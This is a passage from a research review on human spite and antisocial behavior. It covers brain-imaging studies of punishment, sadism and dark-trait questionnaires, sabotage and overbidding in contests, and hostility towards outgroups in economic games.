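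Tania Singer and colleagues (2006) studied enjoyment more directly. Their volunteers played a money game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who didn't, and then watched each of them receive painful electric shocks to the hand. Pain-related brain areas responded in both men and women when the fair player was shocked. In men this response was much weaker for the unfair player, and a reward-related area in the lower striatum became more active. The more a man said he wanted revenge, the more active it was. The volunteers did not cause the pain or pay for it, so any pleasure they felt was at someone's deserved suffering. With 16 people of each sex, the difference between men and women is uncertain, and it may depend on the use of physical pain.

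*Beyond revenge* (2011) partly replicated the 2004 result with a different method. Strobel and colleagues found activity in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, when people punished an unfair division, both as victims and as bystanders. They also linked this activity to a genetic difference in how the brain processes dopamine, but they call that finding preliminary, and the study's 24 participants were far too few to establish it reliably.

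Meta-analyses of such scans have found little sign of reward. They collect the locations of peak activity reported in each study, spread each one over a small area to allow for error, and test where these areas overlap more than they would by chance. In *Brain responses to social punishment*, Zinchenko (2019) combined 17 articles with 383 participants and expected overlap in the lower striatum. She found it next to the insula and in parts of the frontal cortex, but not in the striatum.

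*A meta‐analysis on shared and distinct neural correlates of the decision‐making* (Boccadoro, Wagels and colleagues, 2021) combined 43 experiments with 1,351 people. In 24 of them, people responded to offers in the ultimatum game. In most of the other 19, people competed with a supposed opponent to react fastest, and before each round chose how severely to punish the loser, for example with a noise blast, an electric shock or a loss of money. Across the ultimatum studies, brain activity overlapped in the insula, the cingulate cortex (which is active when people face conflicting demands) and the frontal lobes. Across the aggression studies, it overlapped only in a part of the cingulate associated with movement and pain. The one hint of reward was in the putamen, part of the striatum, which was more consistently active in the ultimatum studies. The putamen was in the same cluster of activity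 as the insula, and Boccadoro and colleagues say that its role needs further study.

These results do not refute the 2004 study. Neither meta-analysis included it, because both were limited to functional magnetic resonance imaging, a different kind of scan. Both also required whole-brain results, which excluded studies that had looked only at the striatum. Most of the ultimatum experiments compared unfair offers with fair ones, and only nine compared refusing with accepting. Averaging reactions to unfair offers mainly shows how people respond to receiving one, so any satisfaction in hitting back would be hard to detect.

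Boccadoro and colleagues describe the motive in the aggression studies as spiteful, but the participants had been provoked, so in the terms used here it was retaliation. Neither meta-analysis covers people who burned the money of a stranger who had done nothing to them. Researchers have therefore done little brain imaging of the behavior that best fits the definition of spite.

### Anger and what relieves it

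Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) asked responders in an ultimatum game how they felt about the offers. Anger explained their refusals better than the judgment that an offer was unfair. If two people agree that an offer of 2 out of 10 is unfair, the angrier one is more likely to refuse it.

Anger does not always lead to punishment. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Zeitzoff (2014) in two cities in southern Israel, where participants whose partner had punished them could pay to destroy some or all of that partner's income. Making people angry increased this destruction in Ofakim, which had seen less rocket fire, and reduced it in Sderot, which had seen more. Meditation training may also weaken the link between anger and punishment. According to *Compassion meditators show less anger, less punishment, and more compensation of victims*, long-term meditators punished unfair players significantly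 less than a comparison group. But people who keep meditating for years may have been less angry to begin with.

Xiao and Houser (2005) let some responders send the proposer a written message along with their decision. These responders refused unfair offers significantly less often than those who could not write. If the responders' aim were to make the proposer poorer, the chance to complain should have made no difference. For some people, then, refusing is a way to express anger that costs them money, and they stop refusing when they can express it in writing instead.

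Some people want an offender to lose money even if nobody tells the offender why. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports a trust game in which some punishment was hidden from the person who received it. Even in secret, people punished more when a player had returned little or nothing than when the player had returned a fair share. Both victims and bystanders did this, and both punished more often and spent more when the offender would know.

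Secrecy can increase money burning, as it did in Abbink and Herrmann's one-shot experiment. People who punish a cheat seem to want the cheat to notice, while people who burn a stranger's money would rather the stranger didn't. Punishers can think of themselves as being in the right and money burners probably can't, which suggests that the two behaviors have different motives.

Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) measured what people feel after taking revenge. Their participants played a public goods game in which one player persuaded the others to contribute and then contributed little. Some participants could punish this free rider. They expected punishing to make them feel better, but those who punished felt worse afterwards than participants who never had the opportunity. Carlsmith and colleagues suggested that punishing someone keeps the punisher thinking about the offense, while people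 who cannot punish find it easier to move on.

The finding by Carlsmith and colleagues fits the caudate results, since de Quervain and colleagues measured anticipation and Carlsmith's team measured mood some minutes later. It doesn't rule out a moment of enjoyment in between, but it is a reason not to treat a person's choice to harm someone as evidence that they enjoyed it.

### People who enjoy cruelty

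On average, revenge may disappoint people. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure everyday sadism, the enjoyment of others' suffering among people in the general population. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tested whether these questionnaires predict behavior.

In their first study, 71 students chose one of four unpleasant jobs. Nine chose to put their hands in painfully cold water, 24 to clean toilets, 19 to help the experimenter kill bugs and 19 to kill bugs themselves. Those who chose to kill bugs dropped live pill bugs, each with a name on its container, into a modified coffee grinder. They did not know that a barrier protected the bugs. Students with higher sadism scores were more likely to choose killing.

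The study has well-known weaknesses as evidence about spite. The victims were insects, and some participants may have crushed them to avoid cleaning a toilet. The sample was also only 71 people, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.23 to be statistically significant. Because of such thresholds, small studies that report a significant effect tend to exaggerate its size.

The second study is closer to a test of spite than the bug study. Students could blast noise at an innocent opponent who would not strike back. When this was easy, those with high scores on sadism and on several other hostile traits did it more. In another version, students had to work through a dull task before they could blast the opponent, and only sadists were willing to do so. Working to hurt someone harmless meets the strong definition of spite.

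Later research with many more people supports the main result. Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) ran eight studies with 2,255 participants in total. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive towards both those who had provoked them and those who had not, even after the researchers accounted for general aggressiveness and other hostile traits. They also enjoyed the aggression more while it lasted, provided they thought the victim had suffered, but their mood got worse afterwards.

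*Our Vulnerable Dark Side* describes laboratory evidence that people with more hostile traits are more willing to hear unpleasant noise themselves when others have to hear it too.

In several experiments with about 4,000 participants in total, Pfattheicher, Lazarević, Westgate and Schindler (2021) bored some people, for example with a dull video, and then gave them the chance to kill worms or destroy other participants' pay. Bored people did so more. When they had other things to do, boredom had this effect only on those with high sadism scores, but when they had nothing else to do, it also affected those with low scores.

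Boredom may explain some of the destruction in joy-of-destruction games. A participant with only one working button on the screen may press it for something to do, which would explain why people destroy less when they also have another task. But boredom explains only why people look for stimulation, not why harming someone should provide it, and the people who chose harm when other entertainment was available were the sadistic ones.

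Pfattheicher and colleagues also found that people with high sadism scores were more likely to punish cooperators in public goods games, particularly when they decided intuitively instead of reflecting. Sadism therefore belongs among the motives for punishing cooperators, along with revenge and competition. It probably doesn't explain why this punishment is so much more common in some cities, such as Muscat, than in others, such as Boston, because nobody has shown that sadism is much more common there.

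### Spitefulness and the dark traits

Psychologists call three hostile traits the Dark Triad: narcissism (a grand view of oneself), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Some now add sadism as a fourth. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* used widely available scales with 242 people, and its sample statements show how differently the traits relate to spite. A scale's reliability is how well the answers to it agree with each other, with a maximum of 1.

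| Trait | Sample statement | Reliability | Closest motive in the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | "People see me as a natural leader." | 0.68 | Standing |
| Machiavellianism | "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way." | 0.75 | Self-interest |
| Psychopathy | "People who mess with me always regret it." | 0.69 | Retaliation |
| Everyday sadism | "I enjoy physically hurting people." | 0.80 | Spite |

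Someone can agree with the statement about psychopathy without ever harming a person who left them alone. A correlation between psychopathy and money burning may therefore show only that vengeful people burn others' money because they expect others to burn theirs.

Marcus and colleagues found the same overlap in their spitefulness scale. Spiteful people scored higher on aggression and on all three Dark Triad traits, and lower on agreeableness, conscientiousness and proneness to guilt. Men scored higher than women, and younger people higher than older ones. In the German panel described earlier, however, men and women made spiteful choices about equally often. Men may be readier to admit to spite, or the scale may measure something the choices don't. The scale also doesn't isolate unprovoked harm, because Martínez and Maner found that high scorers are more willing to pay to punish a cheat.

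Many psychologists think that these traits share a common core. *Our Vulnerable Dark Side* describes it as a tendency to put one's own benefit first while disregarding, accepting or maliciously causing costs to others. In an economic game, someone who merely disregards others takes their money when it is profitable, while someone who is malicious burns their money even when it isn't. *The Dark Triad and framing effects predict selfish behavior* reports that people with high scores acted more selfishly in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Self-interest alone could explain that result, because betraying the partner earns more money in this game.

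Money burning is a better test because it earns the burner nothing. Raihani and Deutchman (2017), whose work Jeon and Mago review, linked higher Dark Triad scores to more destruction, especially in competitive settings. Their Indian participants scored higher than their American ones and were more likely to behave antisocially. If Indians destroy more for some unrelated reason, such as greater distrust of strangers online, the combined data will show a correlation between scores and destruction even if there is none within either country. A link that holds within each country is more convincing evidence.

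General personality traits predict destruction poorly, and Jeon and Mago call the results "decidedly mixed". Kessler and colleagues found less destruction among people who scored high on neuroticism and on extraversion, and more among those open to new experiences. Two studies found more destruction among people with entrepreneurial traits. Abbink and de Haan found no link with willingness to take risks. Few of these findings have an obvious explanation, and a researcher who tests five or more traits in one sample will often find one or two links by chance.

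Findings on mood also conflict. In an experiment by Saadaoui (2024), a good mood made people more destructive, especially if they were confident in their abilities as entrepreneurs. But among the Chinese students surveyed before and after the Covid-19 outbreak, the rise in antisocial behavior was associated with depression and bad moods. Blackwell and Diamond (2017) found that 22 percent of participants destroyed their partner's money in one condition, while nobody did when participants hugged before the game. Besides improving mood, though, a hug makes strangers more familiar with each other and gives them a reason to expect no harm.

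### How much do the traits explain?

Questionnaire scores and single choices in a game seldom correlate above 0.3. A correlation of 0.2 means that the trait accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in behavior, but it can still reflect a noticeable difference between groups. For example, if a quarter of people burn money, and the correlation between scoring in the top half on the questionnaire and burning is 0.2, then about 34 percent of the high scorers burn money, compared with about 16 percent of the low scorers.

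The effect of circumstances is no larger by this measure. With groups of equal size, the gap between hidden and open burning in Abbink and Herrmann's experiment also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. A trait correlation of 0.2 is therefore about as large as the effect of secrecy, one of the best-known influences on money burning.

Adding correlated traits improves prediction only slightly. Suppose sadism and psychopathy each correlate at 0.25 with destruction and at 0.6 with each other. Sadism alone then explains about 6.3 percent of the variation in destruction, and the two together explain 7.8 percent. It is also hard to tell which trait matters, because most people who score high on one score high on the other. The experiment by Buckels and colleagues, in which only sadists worked for the chance to do harm, separates the traits better than statistical adjustment does.

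Measurement error lowers the observed correlation between sadism and money burning. No correlation between two measures can exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the sadism scale has a reliability of 0.80 and a single burning decision has one of 0.50, the highest possible correlation is 0.63, even if sadism alone causes the burning. Repeated decisions would raise that limit. So would a game that removes other motives, because players who burn out of fear make it harder to distinguish sadists from everyone else. Most studies of dark traits have used one decision per person, or games in which both players can do harm. They probably understate how much the traits matter to spite in the strict sense, and are more informative about hostility in general.

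## Does competing for a prize make people sabotage and overspend?

In most of the games described so far, players earned nothing by making a stranger poorer. In a contest, only one player gets the prize, so harming a rival can be profitable because it improves one's own chances. Even a selfish player will do some harm, so only harm beyond the profitable amount can be evidence of spite. Contestants can harm a rival by sabotage, or by spending so much that the rival's chances shrink.

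### Sabotage for a prize

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) ran an experiment with 336 German students. In the main version, one player acted as an employer, called the principal, for three agents over 30 rounds. Each round, the principal chose the total wages and the gap between the winner's prize and the losers'. The agents then chose how much effort to make, which raised their own output, and how much to sabotage, which lowered the output of both other agents. Chance raised or lowered each agent's output by up to 60 units, and the agent with the highest output won.

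An agent who chose an amount s of sabotage paid s²/20 "talers", so each further unit cost about s/10. Each unit raised the chance of winning by 1/120, which was worth 1/120 of the prize gap. A selfish agent should therefore stop when sabotage equals one twelfth of the gap. The last column below is approximate because it adds Harbring and Irlenbusch's estimated effect of each gap to the average sabotage at equal wages.

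| Prize gap (talers) | Profitable sabotage | Estimated actual sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 48 | 4 | 10.1 |
| 96 | 8 | 11.0 |
| 144 | 12 | 12.1 |
| 192 | 16 | 13.9 |

Agents sabotaged more when the prize gap was larger, but the increase was about half as steep as the theory predicts. They went furthest above the most profitable amount when there was little or nothing to win, and fell short of it at the largest gap. Spite should produce the opposite pattern, because beating a rival takes more money from them when the gap is large. Mistakes fit the pattern better, because nobody could choose less than zero sabotage, so when the most profitable amount was zero, any mistake had to be an excess.

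Sabotage at equal wages hurt the principal, who earned 3 talers per unit of output, but not the other agents, whose pay was fixed. An agent who chose a sabotage level of 5.7 paid about 1.6 talers and cost the principal about 34, so some agents may have resented the principal. When the experimenters described the players as an employer and employees and called the harmful choice "sabotage", the average at equal wages fell to 2.3, though the difference was only marginally significant. The plain word may have embarrassed people or helped them understand what they were doing.

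In earlier tournaments, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008, *How many winners are good to have*) found that the number of players had virtually no effect on behavior, as their theory had predicted.

### Understating a rival's work

Sabotage at work is often subtler than destroying someone's output. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), 160 students spent 30 minutes printing letters and putting them into hand-addressed envelopes. The students then counted the envelopes in one another's boxes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A mail carrier later did the same, to provide a neutral standard.

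Workers earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in some sessions the best worker also won $25. When workers' reports of one another's output affected who won, a selfish worker should have reported zero for every rival. Only nine of about 280 reports were zero. On average, workers credited a rival with 7.6 adjusted envelopes, while the mail carrier credited the rival with 9.6. They sabotaged one another, but far less than selfish workers would have, so spite isn't needed to explain the sabotage.

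Workers also understated their rivals' output by about one envelope when there was a bonus but their reports affected nobody's pay. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the two-envelope understatement in the other tournament and attribute 47 percent of the sabotage to an emotional reaction to competition. That share is very uncertain, because the one-envelope difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Workers may also have been flattering themselves rather than trying to do harm, since these false reports didn't reduce their rivals' pay.

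In the tournament where reports counted, only 60 percent of workers expected the others to report their output correctly. Those who did undercounted others less, so expectations mattered here as they did in money burning. Workers also produced less in this tournament, 12.3 envelopes each against 14.8 when reports did not count.

### Sabotage for rank alone

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) removed the prize in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*. Their 585 French students decoded numbers into letters for €1 per round, however much they produced, in groups of three that changed every round. In the sabotage version, students saw their group's ranking and could then pay 5 cents for each unit they removed from another member's score. The victim lost no money and did not learn who was responsible.

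In an average round, 6.9 percent of the students bought sabotage, and 34.7 percent did so at least once in ten rounds. When the computer also gave the best performer a gold medal and the worst a donkey hat, these figures rose to 13.8 and 51.4 percent. Without these awards, saboteurs spent about a fifth of their pay for the round.

Saboteurs mostly targeted someone who had tied with them or ranked just above them. Charness and colleagues argue that people who simply enjoyed doing harm would have attacked the lowest-ranked player as readily as the highest. The pattern suggests that saboteurs wanted a higher rank, which, like a positional preference, counts as spite if the person values the lead for itself. But new partners could see how often a student had come first or last, so some saboteurs may have been protecting their reputation. Others were taking blind revenge, since students who had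 lost points to sabotage bought more of it in the next round, when they had new partners. Students also sabotaged less when the whole group came from the same school, a group effect that the next section covers.

In another version, students could pay to inflate their own score instead. Without medals, 15.3 percent did so in an average round, about twice the share who paid for sabotage. Inflating one's own score can move a student past both rivals at once, so it serves a desire for rank better than sabotage does, but it is less useful to someone who wants others to do badly. However, each student was offered only one of the two options, so nobody had to choose between them.

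The threat of sabotage reduced output more than the sabotage itself did. Students who could see their rank but could not sabotage one another decoded 28.8 items per round. When sabotage was possible, students decoded 25.5, and the sabotage removed only another 0.4.

### The lottery contest

Economists also study contests in which nobody can touch a rival's work. In a lottery contest, each player spends money to win a prize, loses that money whatever happens, and has a chance of winning equal to their share of the total spending. If two players spend x_i and x_j on a prize worth V, player i can expect to earn

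V · x_i/(x_i + x_j) − x_i

Spending one more unit raises the chance of winning by x_j/(x_i + x_j)². A selfish player keeps spending until this increase, multiplied by V, equals one unit. If both players spend the same amount x, the increase is 1/(4x), so V/(4x) = 1 and x = V/4. For a prize of 100, each player spends 25, wins half the time and earns a net 25 on average.

Now suppose each player subtracts s times the rival's payoff from their own. Winning is then worth V for the money and a further sV for keeping the prize from the rival. The rival's spending also enters the calculation, but player i cannot change it. The condition becomes (1 + s)V/(4x) = 1, so each player spends

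x = (1 + s)V/4

| Spite s | Spending by each player | Average earnings of each | Excess over the selfish amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 37.50 | 12.50 | 50% |
| 0.72 | 43 | 7 | 72% |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

Overspending is a cheap way to harm a rival. If the rival spends 25, a player who raises their own spending from 25 to 30 loses only 0.45 on average, while the rival loses 4.55. The player pays about 0.1 for each unit the rival loses, half the price in the Rennes experiment. But the loss is so small that a player who overspends by mistake hardly notices it.

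### How much people overspend

Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments with lottery contests. In 28 of them, players spent significantly more than predicted for people who care only about their own earnings. The median excess was 72 percent, and in some experiments players lost money on average.

If spite were the only cause, a 72 percent excess between two players would require an s of 0.72. Someone with that much spite would refuse any ultimatum offer below 42 percent, but most people accept 40 percent. However, many of the contests had more than two players. Sheremeta's regression predicts an excess of about 22 percent for two players who change partners every round and start with as much money as the prize is worth. An s of 0.22 is more believable, but it would have to describe the average player. People with that much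 spite would pay 1 to destroy 5 of a stranger's money, which the Rennes deciders did in only about a quarter of cases.

The effect of the number of players is a bigger problem for spite as an explanation. If players subtract s times the payoff of each rival from their own, they spend a fraction s more than selfish players would, however many rivals there are. If they subtract s times the rivals' average payoff, the excess is s/(n − 1) for n players, so it shrinks as the group grows. Yet Lim and colleagues (2012), whose experiment Sheremeta describes, found an excess of 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. For a prize of 100, nine selfish players would spend about 10 each. With an excess of 230 percent, nine players spend about 33 each, or nearly three times the prize in total.

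### Mistakes and the joy of winning

Mistakes can explain why larger groups overspend more. The selfish amount falls as the number of players rises, but confused players do not know this and may spend any part of the money they hold. Sheremeta tested this idea with four players and a prize of 120, for which the selfish amount is 22.5. Players choosing at random would average 30 if they had 60 to spend and 20 if they had 40. The real averages were 29.3 and 21.0. Spite doesn't explain why the players with 40 spent less than the selfish amount.

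That doesn't mean everyone chose at random. Players with more money may also feel freer to spend it. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, report that in later analyses of the same 30 experiments, excess spending first rose and then fell as players had more to spend. Random choice alone would make it keep rising.

Wrong guesses about the rival do not explain overspending in a two-player contest. If the prize is V and the rival spends x_j, a selfish player should spend √(V·x_j) − x_j, which is never more than V/4. For a prize of 100, no expectation about the rival can justify a selfish player spending more than 25. Fear of what the other player will do, which explains much money burning, therefore gives a selfish player no reason to overspend.

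Players may also enjoy winning. If a win is worth an extra w to them, they spend (V + w)/4, so for a prize of 100, a joy of winning worth 20 leads to the same choice as an s of 0.2. Changing the prize separates the two motives, because spite raises spending by the same percentage for any prize, while a fixed joy of winning adds the same amount even when there is no prize. Sheremeta used this difference in an experiment where players first competed for a prize of 120 over 30 rounds and then for no prize. More than 40 percent still spent money when there was no prize.

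The spite formula predicts no spending on a worthless prize, since losing it doesn't make a rival poorer. The many players who spent anyway therefore wanted to win for its own sake, though some may have enjoyed keeping others from winning. Players who spent more on the worthless prize also tended to spend more on the real one, but the correlation was only 0.31. Mago, Samak and Sheremeta (2016) combined a joy of winning with a concern for relative payoffs in one model. With both motives, each player's predicted spending in a two-player contest becomes ((1 + s)V + w)/4, where w is the value of winning itself, so an experimenter needs at least two different prize values to estimate s and w separately.

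### Fairness, impulse and what the bids cannot show

Even people who dislike inequality may overspend. Herrmann and Orzen (2008), in *The appearance of homo rivalis*, set out to measure the role of spite and showed that existing evidence of excessive spending is in theory compatible with fairness. The Fehr-Schmidt formula shows how. If players compare their final payoffs, losing leaves them behind and winning puts them ahead, so each spends

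x = (V/4) · (1 + α − β)/(1 + (α − β)/2)

This is more than V/4 whenever α is larger than β. With the averages Nunnari and Pozzi found in games, an α of 0.83 and a β of 0.23, players would spend about 31 on a prize of 100. That is 23 percent more than V/4, almost the same excess as Sheremeta predicts for two players, even though no player here enjoys being ahead. With Nunnari and Pozzi's averages from choices about a passive person, an α of 0.24 and a β of 0.37, players would spend slightly less than 25.

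Impulsiveness may also explain overspending, a possibility Sheremeta (2016) considered in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*. A player who bids before working out how much the prize justifies spending may overspend without thinking about the rival. Time pressure should make this worse, whereas a spiteful player should still overspend after careful thought.

Sheremeta reports that in tournaments where players choose only how much effort to make, average effort is close to the selfish prediction. Spite and the joy of winning should both raise effort, because both make winning worth more than the prize, so this result is further evidence against a general taste for beating others. Spite may still affect some contestants, but average overspending in lottery contests does not measure it.

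Second-price auctions, which Karakostas and colleagues left out of their meta-analysis, raise the same difficulty. Someone who values an item at 60 and bids 95 may want to make the winner pay more or may have misunderstood the rules.

### After the contest

Once the prize has gone to the winner, nobody can profit by harming a rival. Jauernig and colleagues (2016) studied winners and losers destroying each other's money at this stage. A loser who burns the winner's money may be envious, or angry about losing, as Brown and Cason's losers may have been.

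A winner who burns a loser's money is already ahead and has no defeat to avenge, so spite is a more natural explanation. But when both can burn, the winner may retaliate in advance because they expect a resentful loser to burn their money, as some people probably did in the later experiment by Jauernig and Uhl. Letting only the winner burn would remove that motive.

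## Are people more spiteful towards other groups?

In the status contest by Charness and colleagues, students may have gone easier on schoolmates because they liked them, or harder on other students because they wanted them to lose. Only the second motive is spite, but most experiments show just a gap between how people treat insiders and outsiders, which either motive can produce.

### Punishing on behalf of one's own clan

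Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) ran the third-party punishment game with two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. Player A divided 10 kina, the national currency, with player B. Player C, an observer with 5 kina, could pay 1 to take 3 from A, or 2 to take 6. Bernhard and colleagues used the strategy method, with 11 possible divisions. Players knew which clan the other two came from, but not who they were.

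With two clans, an observer can be in four situations.

| Who belongs to the observer's clan | Example with a Wolimbka observer | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Offender and victim | A Wolimbka shortchanges a Wolimbka | Heavier |
| Victim only | A Ngenika shortchanges a Wolimbka | Heavier |
| Offender only | A Wolimbka shortchanges a Ngenika | Lighter |
| Neither | A Ngenika shortchanges a Ngenika | Lighter |

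Observers punished much more when the victim belonged to their own clan, whichever clan the offender came from. A dislike of unequal payoffs cannot explain this, because the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that an observer who sees A keep everything will spend the first kina if α + β/2 exceeds 1, regardless of the players' clans.

Spite towards the other clan cannot explain the pattern either. A Wolimbka observer who wanted outsiders to lose money could take it from a Ngenika who had cheated another Ngenika at the same price as from one who had cheated a Wolimbka. But observers took much less when the victim was a Ngenika. Their loyalty to their clan showed mainly in how little they did for victims from outside it.

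People in A's position expected observers from their own clan to be lenient, and they broke the sharing norm more often when the observer was from their clan. Some of them were probably too optimistic, because observers also defended members of their clan against each other.

Earlier experiments had found that observers who share a group with the victim punish offenders from another group more harshly than offenders from their own. To find out why, Schiller and colleagues (2014) added offenders who belonged to neither group. Observers punished them less than those from the other group but more than those from their own, so hostility towards the other group and favoritism towards their own both contributed.

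Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) note that observers can be harsher on an offender from their own group when the offender's guilt is highly certain. They also point out that experiments with observers do not show how victims respond to an offender from another group.

### Helping one side or harming the other

Contests between groups have the same ambiguity. Suppose two groups of n people, instead of two players, enter a lottery contest for a prize that pays V to every member of the winning group. Each member adds a to their own satisfaction for every unit a teammate earns, and subtracts s for every unit a rival earns. Each group then spends a total of

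X = (V/4) · (1 + a(n − 1) + s·n)

With three members in each group and a prize V of 100, each group spends 25 if its members are selfish. Each group spends 40 if its members care about each other (a = 0.3, s = 0), and also 40 if they resent their rivals instead (a = 0, s = 0.2). An experimenter who sees a group spend 40 therefore can't tell which of the two motives its members have.

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed a game that separates the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm another. It builds on an older game, the Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two groups of three face each other. Suppose each player can keep 2 units or give them up, and giving them up pays 1 unit to each member of the player's own group, including the giver. The giver loses 1 unit overall and the group gains 1. In the older game, giving also takes 1 unit from each member of the other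 group, so players cannot help their teammates without harming their rivals.

Halevy and colleagues added a fund that helps the player's own group as much as the harmful fund does but doesn't affect the other group. Giving to the harmful fund costs no more than giving to this one, so a player who put even a small value on the rivals' loss should choose the harmful fund.

Few players contributed to the fund that harmed the other group when they could help their own group without it. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) found that contributions to the harmful fund were about 30 percent in the older game, which had no harmless alternative, and about 6 percent when players had one. About four fifths of what looked like aggression in the older game therefore disappeared. Results were similar in a repeated version, even when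 the groups had first played several rounds with only the harmful fund.

The 6 percent may slightly underestimate hostility. When the two funds appear side by side, a player who chooses the harmful one is plainly choosing to do harm, and people destroy less when they have no excuse. Some players may have been willing to hurt the other group if they could tell themselves they were helping their own.

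### Football fans and party supporters

The groups in these experiments were artificial, and their members had no reason to dislike the other group. Weisel and Böhm repeated the game online with 395 fans of four German football clubs. They put each fan in a group with two others who supported the same club. The opposing group supported the same club, a club with no special rivalry, or a bitter rival, such as Schalke for Dortmund fans. Each fan could keep €40 or give it up for the group.

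Weisel and Böhm also created a version in which nobody could harm the other group. Fans could help only their own group, or help both groups at no extra cost. A fan who helps only their own group withholds a free benefit from the other, which is a mild case of the no-gain version of spite.

| | Fans who helped their own group without hostility | Fans who chose the hostile option |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile option harms the other group | 56% | 23% |
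| Hostile option withholds help from the other group | 53% | 35% |

The remaining fans kept their money. The share who harmed the other group, 23 percent, is far above the 4 to 6 percent in the earlier experiments, but rivalry can't be the reason, because fans chose the harmful option about as often against supporters of their own club as against a bitter rival. A more likely reason is that the decision was nearly hypothetical. Weisel and Böhm paid only six of the 395 participants, so the €40 was worth about 60 cents to each fan on average, and any gesture cost them little.

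Rivalry did matter when fans could withhold help. Against a bitter rival, 60 percent refused to let the other group benefit, even though sharing cost nothing. Participants were split across nine versions of the experiment, so that figure comes from only about 44 people, and the true share could be from about 45 to 75 percent.

The same pattern appeared among 1,550 German students who supported one of four mainstream parties. They withheld help more from supporters of opposing mainstream parties than from fellow supporters, but were not significantly more willing to actively harm them. Students were more hostile when the other group supported the National Democratic Party, a far-right party that they saw as morally different from their own. Of those who gave up their money, about half chose the harmful option over the harmless one, and 85 percent withheld help when that was the hostile choice.

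Weisel and Böhm suggest that people find it worse to cause a loss than to let someone miss a gain. At Rennes, where players were not divided into groups, people refused to give about as often as they burned money. Withholding help may be easier to justify when the other person belongs to a disliked group. The students may also have been protesting against far-right views they found immoral, in which case they were enforcing a norm as well as doing harm.

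### Destroying outsiders' money

Arbitrary group labels seem to have little effect in games where people can destroy a stranger's money. Jeon and Mago report that when Simunovic and colleagues assigned players to groups at random, they struck first about equally often against insiders and outsiders. Chowdhury and colleagues also found no effect of such labels in conflict games between groups (2016) and between individuals (2025). Small experiments can easily miss a modest bias, but Jeon and Mago conclude that only a strong identity, such as ethnicity or politics, makes people more destructive towards outsiders.

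Bauer and colleagues (2018) let some adolescents in eastern Slovakia destroy money belonging to a member of the Roma minority, and others destroy money belonging to someone of their own ethnicity. When their peers behaved destructively, the adolescents were more than twice as likely to follow their example if the target was Roma. When their peers were peaceful, they treated both groups almost the same.

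The adolescents copied their peers more often when the target was Roma, so a wish to fit in doesn't fully explain their behavior. Nor does a simple wish to hurt Roma, because those with peaceful peers showed almost no discrimination. An experiment that tested only this group would have found little sign of it. Bauer and colleagues also asked what behavior was appropriate, and found that judgments about harming Roma depended more on the circumstances than judgments about harming other people. The peers' behavior may therefore have shown the adolescents that harming Roma was acceptable, much as chance gives players an excuse in a hidden treatment.

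War may leave lasting hostility between groups. Chuah and colleagues (2019) studied Acehnese and Javanese people in Indonesia, where a civil conflict in Aceh lasted from 1976 to 2005. Jeon and Mago report that participants who had experienced the conflict were more destructive, especially towards the other ethnic group, and that the increase towards the other group was larger among women. People were not exposed to the conflict at random, so those who experienced it may already have differed from the others. Some of the destruction may also have been pre-emptive retaliation, if they expected more harm from the other group.

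In Saleh's study of Syrian refugees, people destroyed more money belonging to residents of other camp districts than to residents of their own. A camp district is a much weaker identity than ethnicity, but people may also have spared their neighbors' money because they knew them or expected to meet them again.

### Political opponents

In the unilateral American experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), participants sometimes learned the other person's income, political party or both. People from both parties destroyed more money when they knew the other person's party. Democrats responded strongly to party whatever the other person earned, while Republicans responded to it only when they did not know the other person's income. Unlike Democrats, Republicans also destroyed more when incomes were unequal.

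Jeon and Mago infer that party and income are substitutes for Republicans, possibly because Republicans who saw only a party label used it to guess whether the other person was richer. If so, their apparent hostility to Democrats was partly a dislike of having less money than someone else. That explanation doesn't fit the Democrats, whose reaction to the label is better evidence of hostility towards the other party. Because destruction was free, the experiment cannot show how much either side would have paid to destroy the other's money.

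Mill and Morgan (2022) also found that Americans were more spiteful towards political opponents, especially Clinton voters towards Trump supporters. Trump voters were more spiteful in general but treated both sides alike. Clinton voters would therefore rank as more spiteful if spite were measured by the gap between how people treat insiders and outsiders, but Trump voters could rank higher if it were measured by the total harm done to strangers.

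Hall and Whitt (2024) tested whether dislike of political opponents makes Americans willing to reduce those opponents' earnings. They found that concern for relative status and a wish to punish explained the destruction. Concern for status counts as spite if people value being ahead for its own sake. The wish to punish is closer to what the observers in Papua New Guinea did, except that the opponent had done nothing in the game. Some partisans, however, may see a vote for the other side as an offense.

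### What the averages hide

Across all the kinds of game in their meta-analysis, Karakostas and colleagues found no good evidence that players destroyed more when facing an outsider than when the experiment involved no groups. They had expected to find this difference.

| Target | Decisions to destroy | Share of maximum destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No groups in the experiment | 29% | 19% |
| Member of another group | 30% | 27% |
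| Member of the player's own group | 28% | 26% |

In the joy-of-destruction and money-burning games alone, players destroyed about 6 percentage points more of the maximum possible when facing an outsider than when there were no groups. When Karakostas and colleagues controlled for features such as the setting and region of the experiment, the difference fell to about 5 points and was only marginally significant. With the same controls, players did not destroy significantly more often when facing an outsider than when there were no groups.

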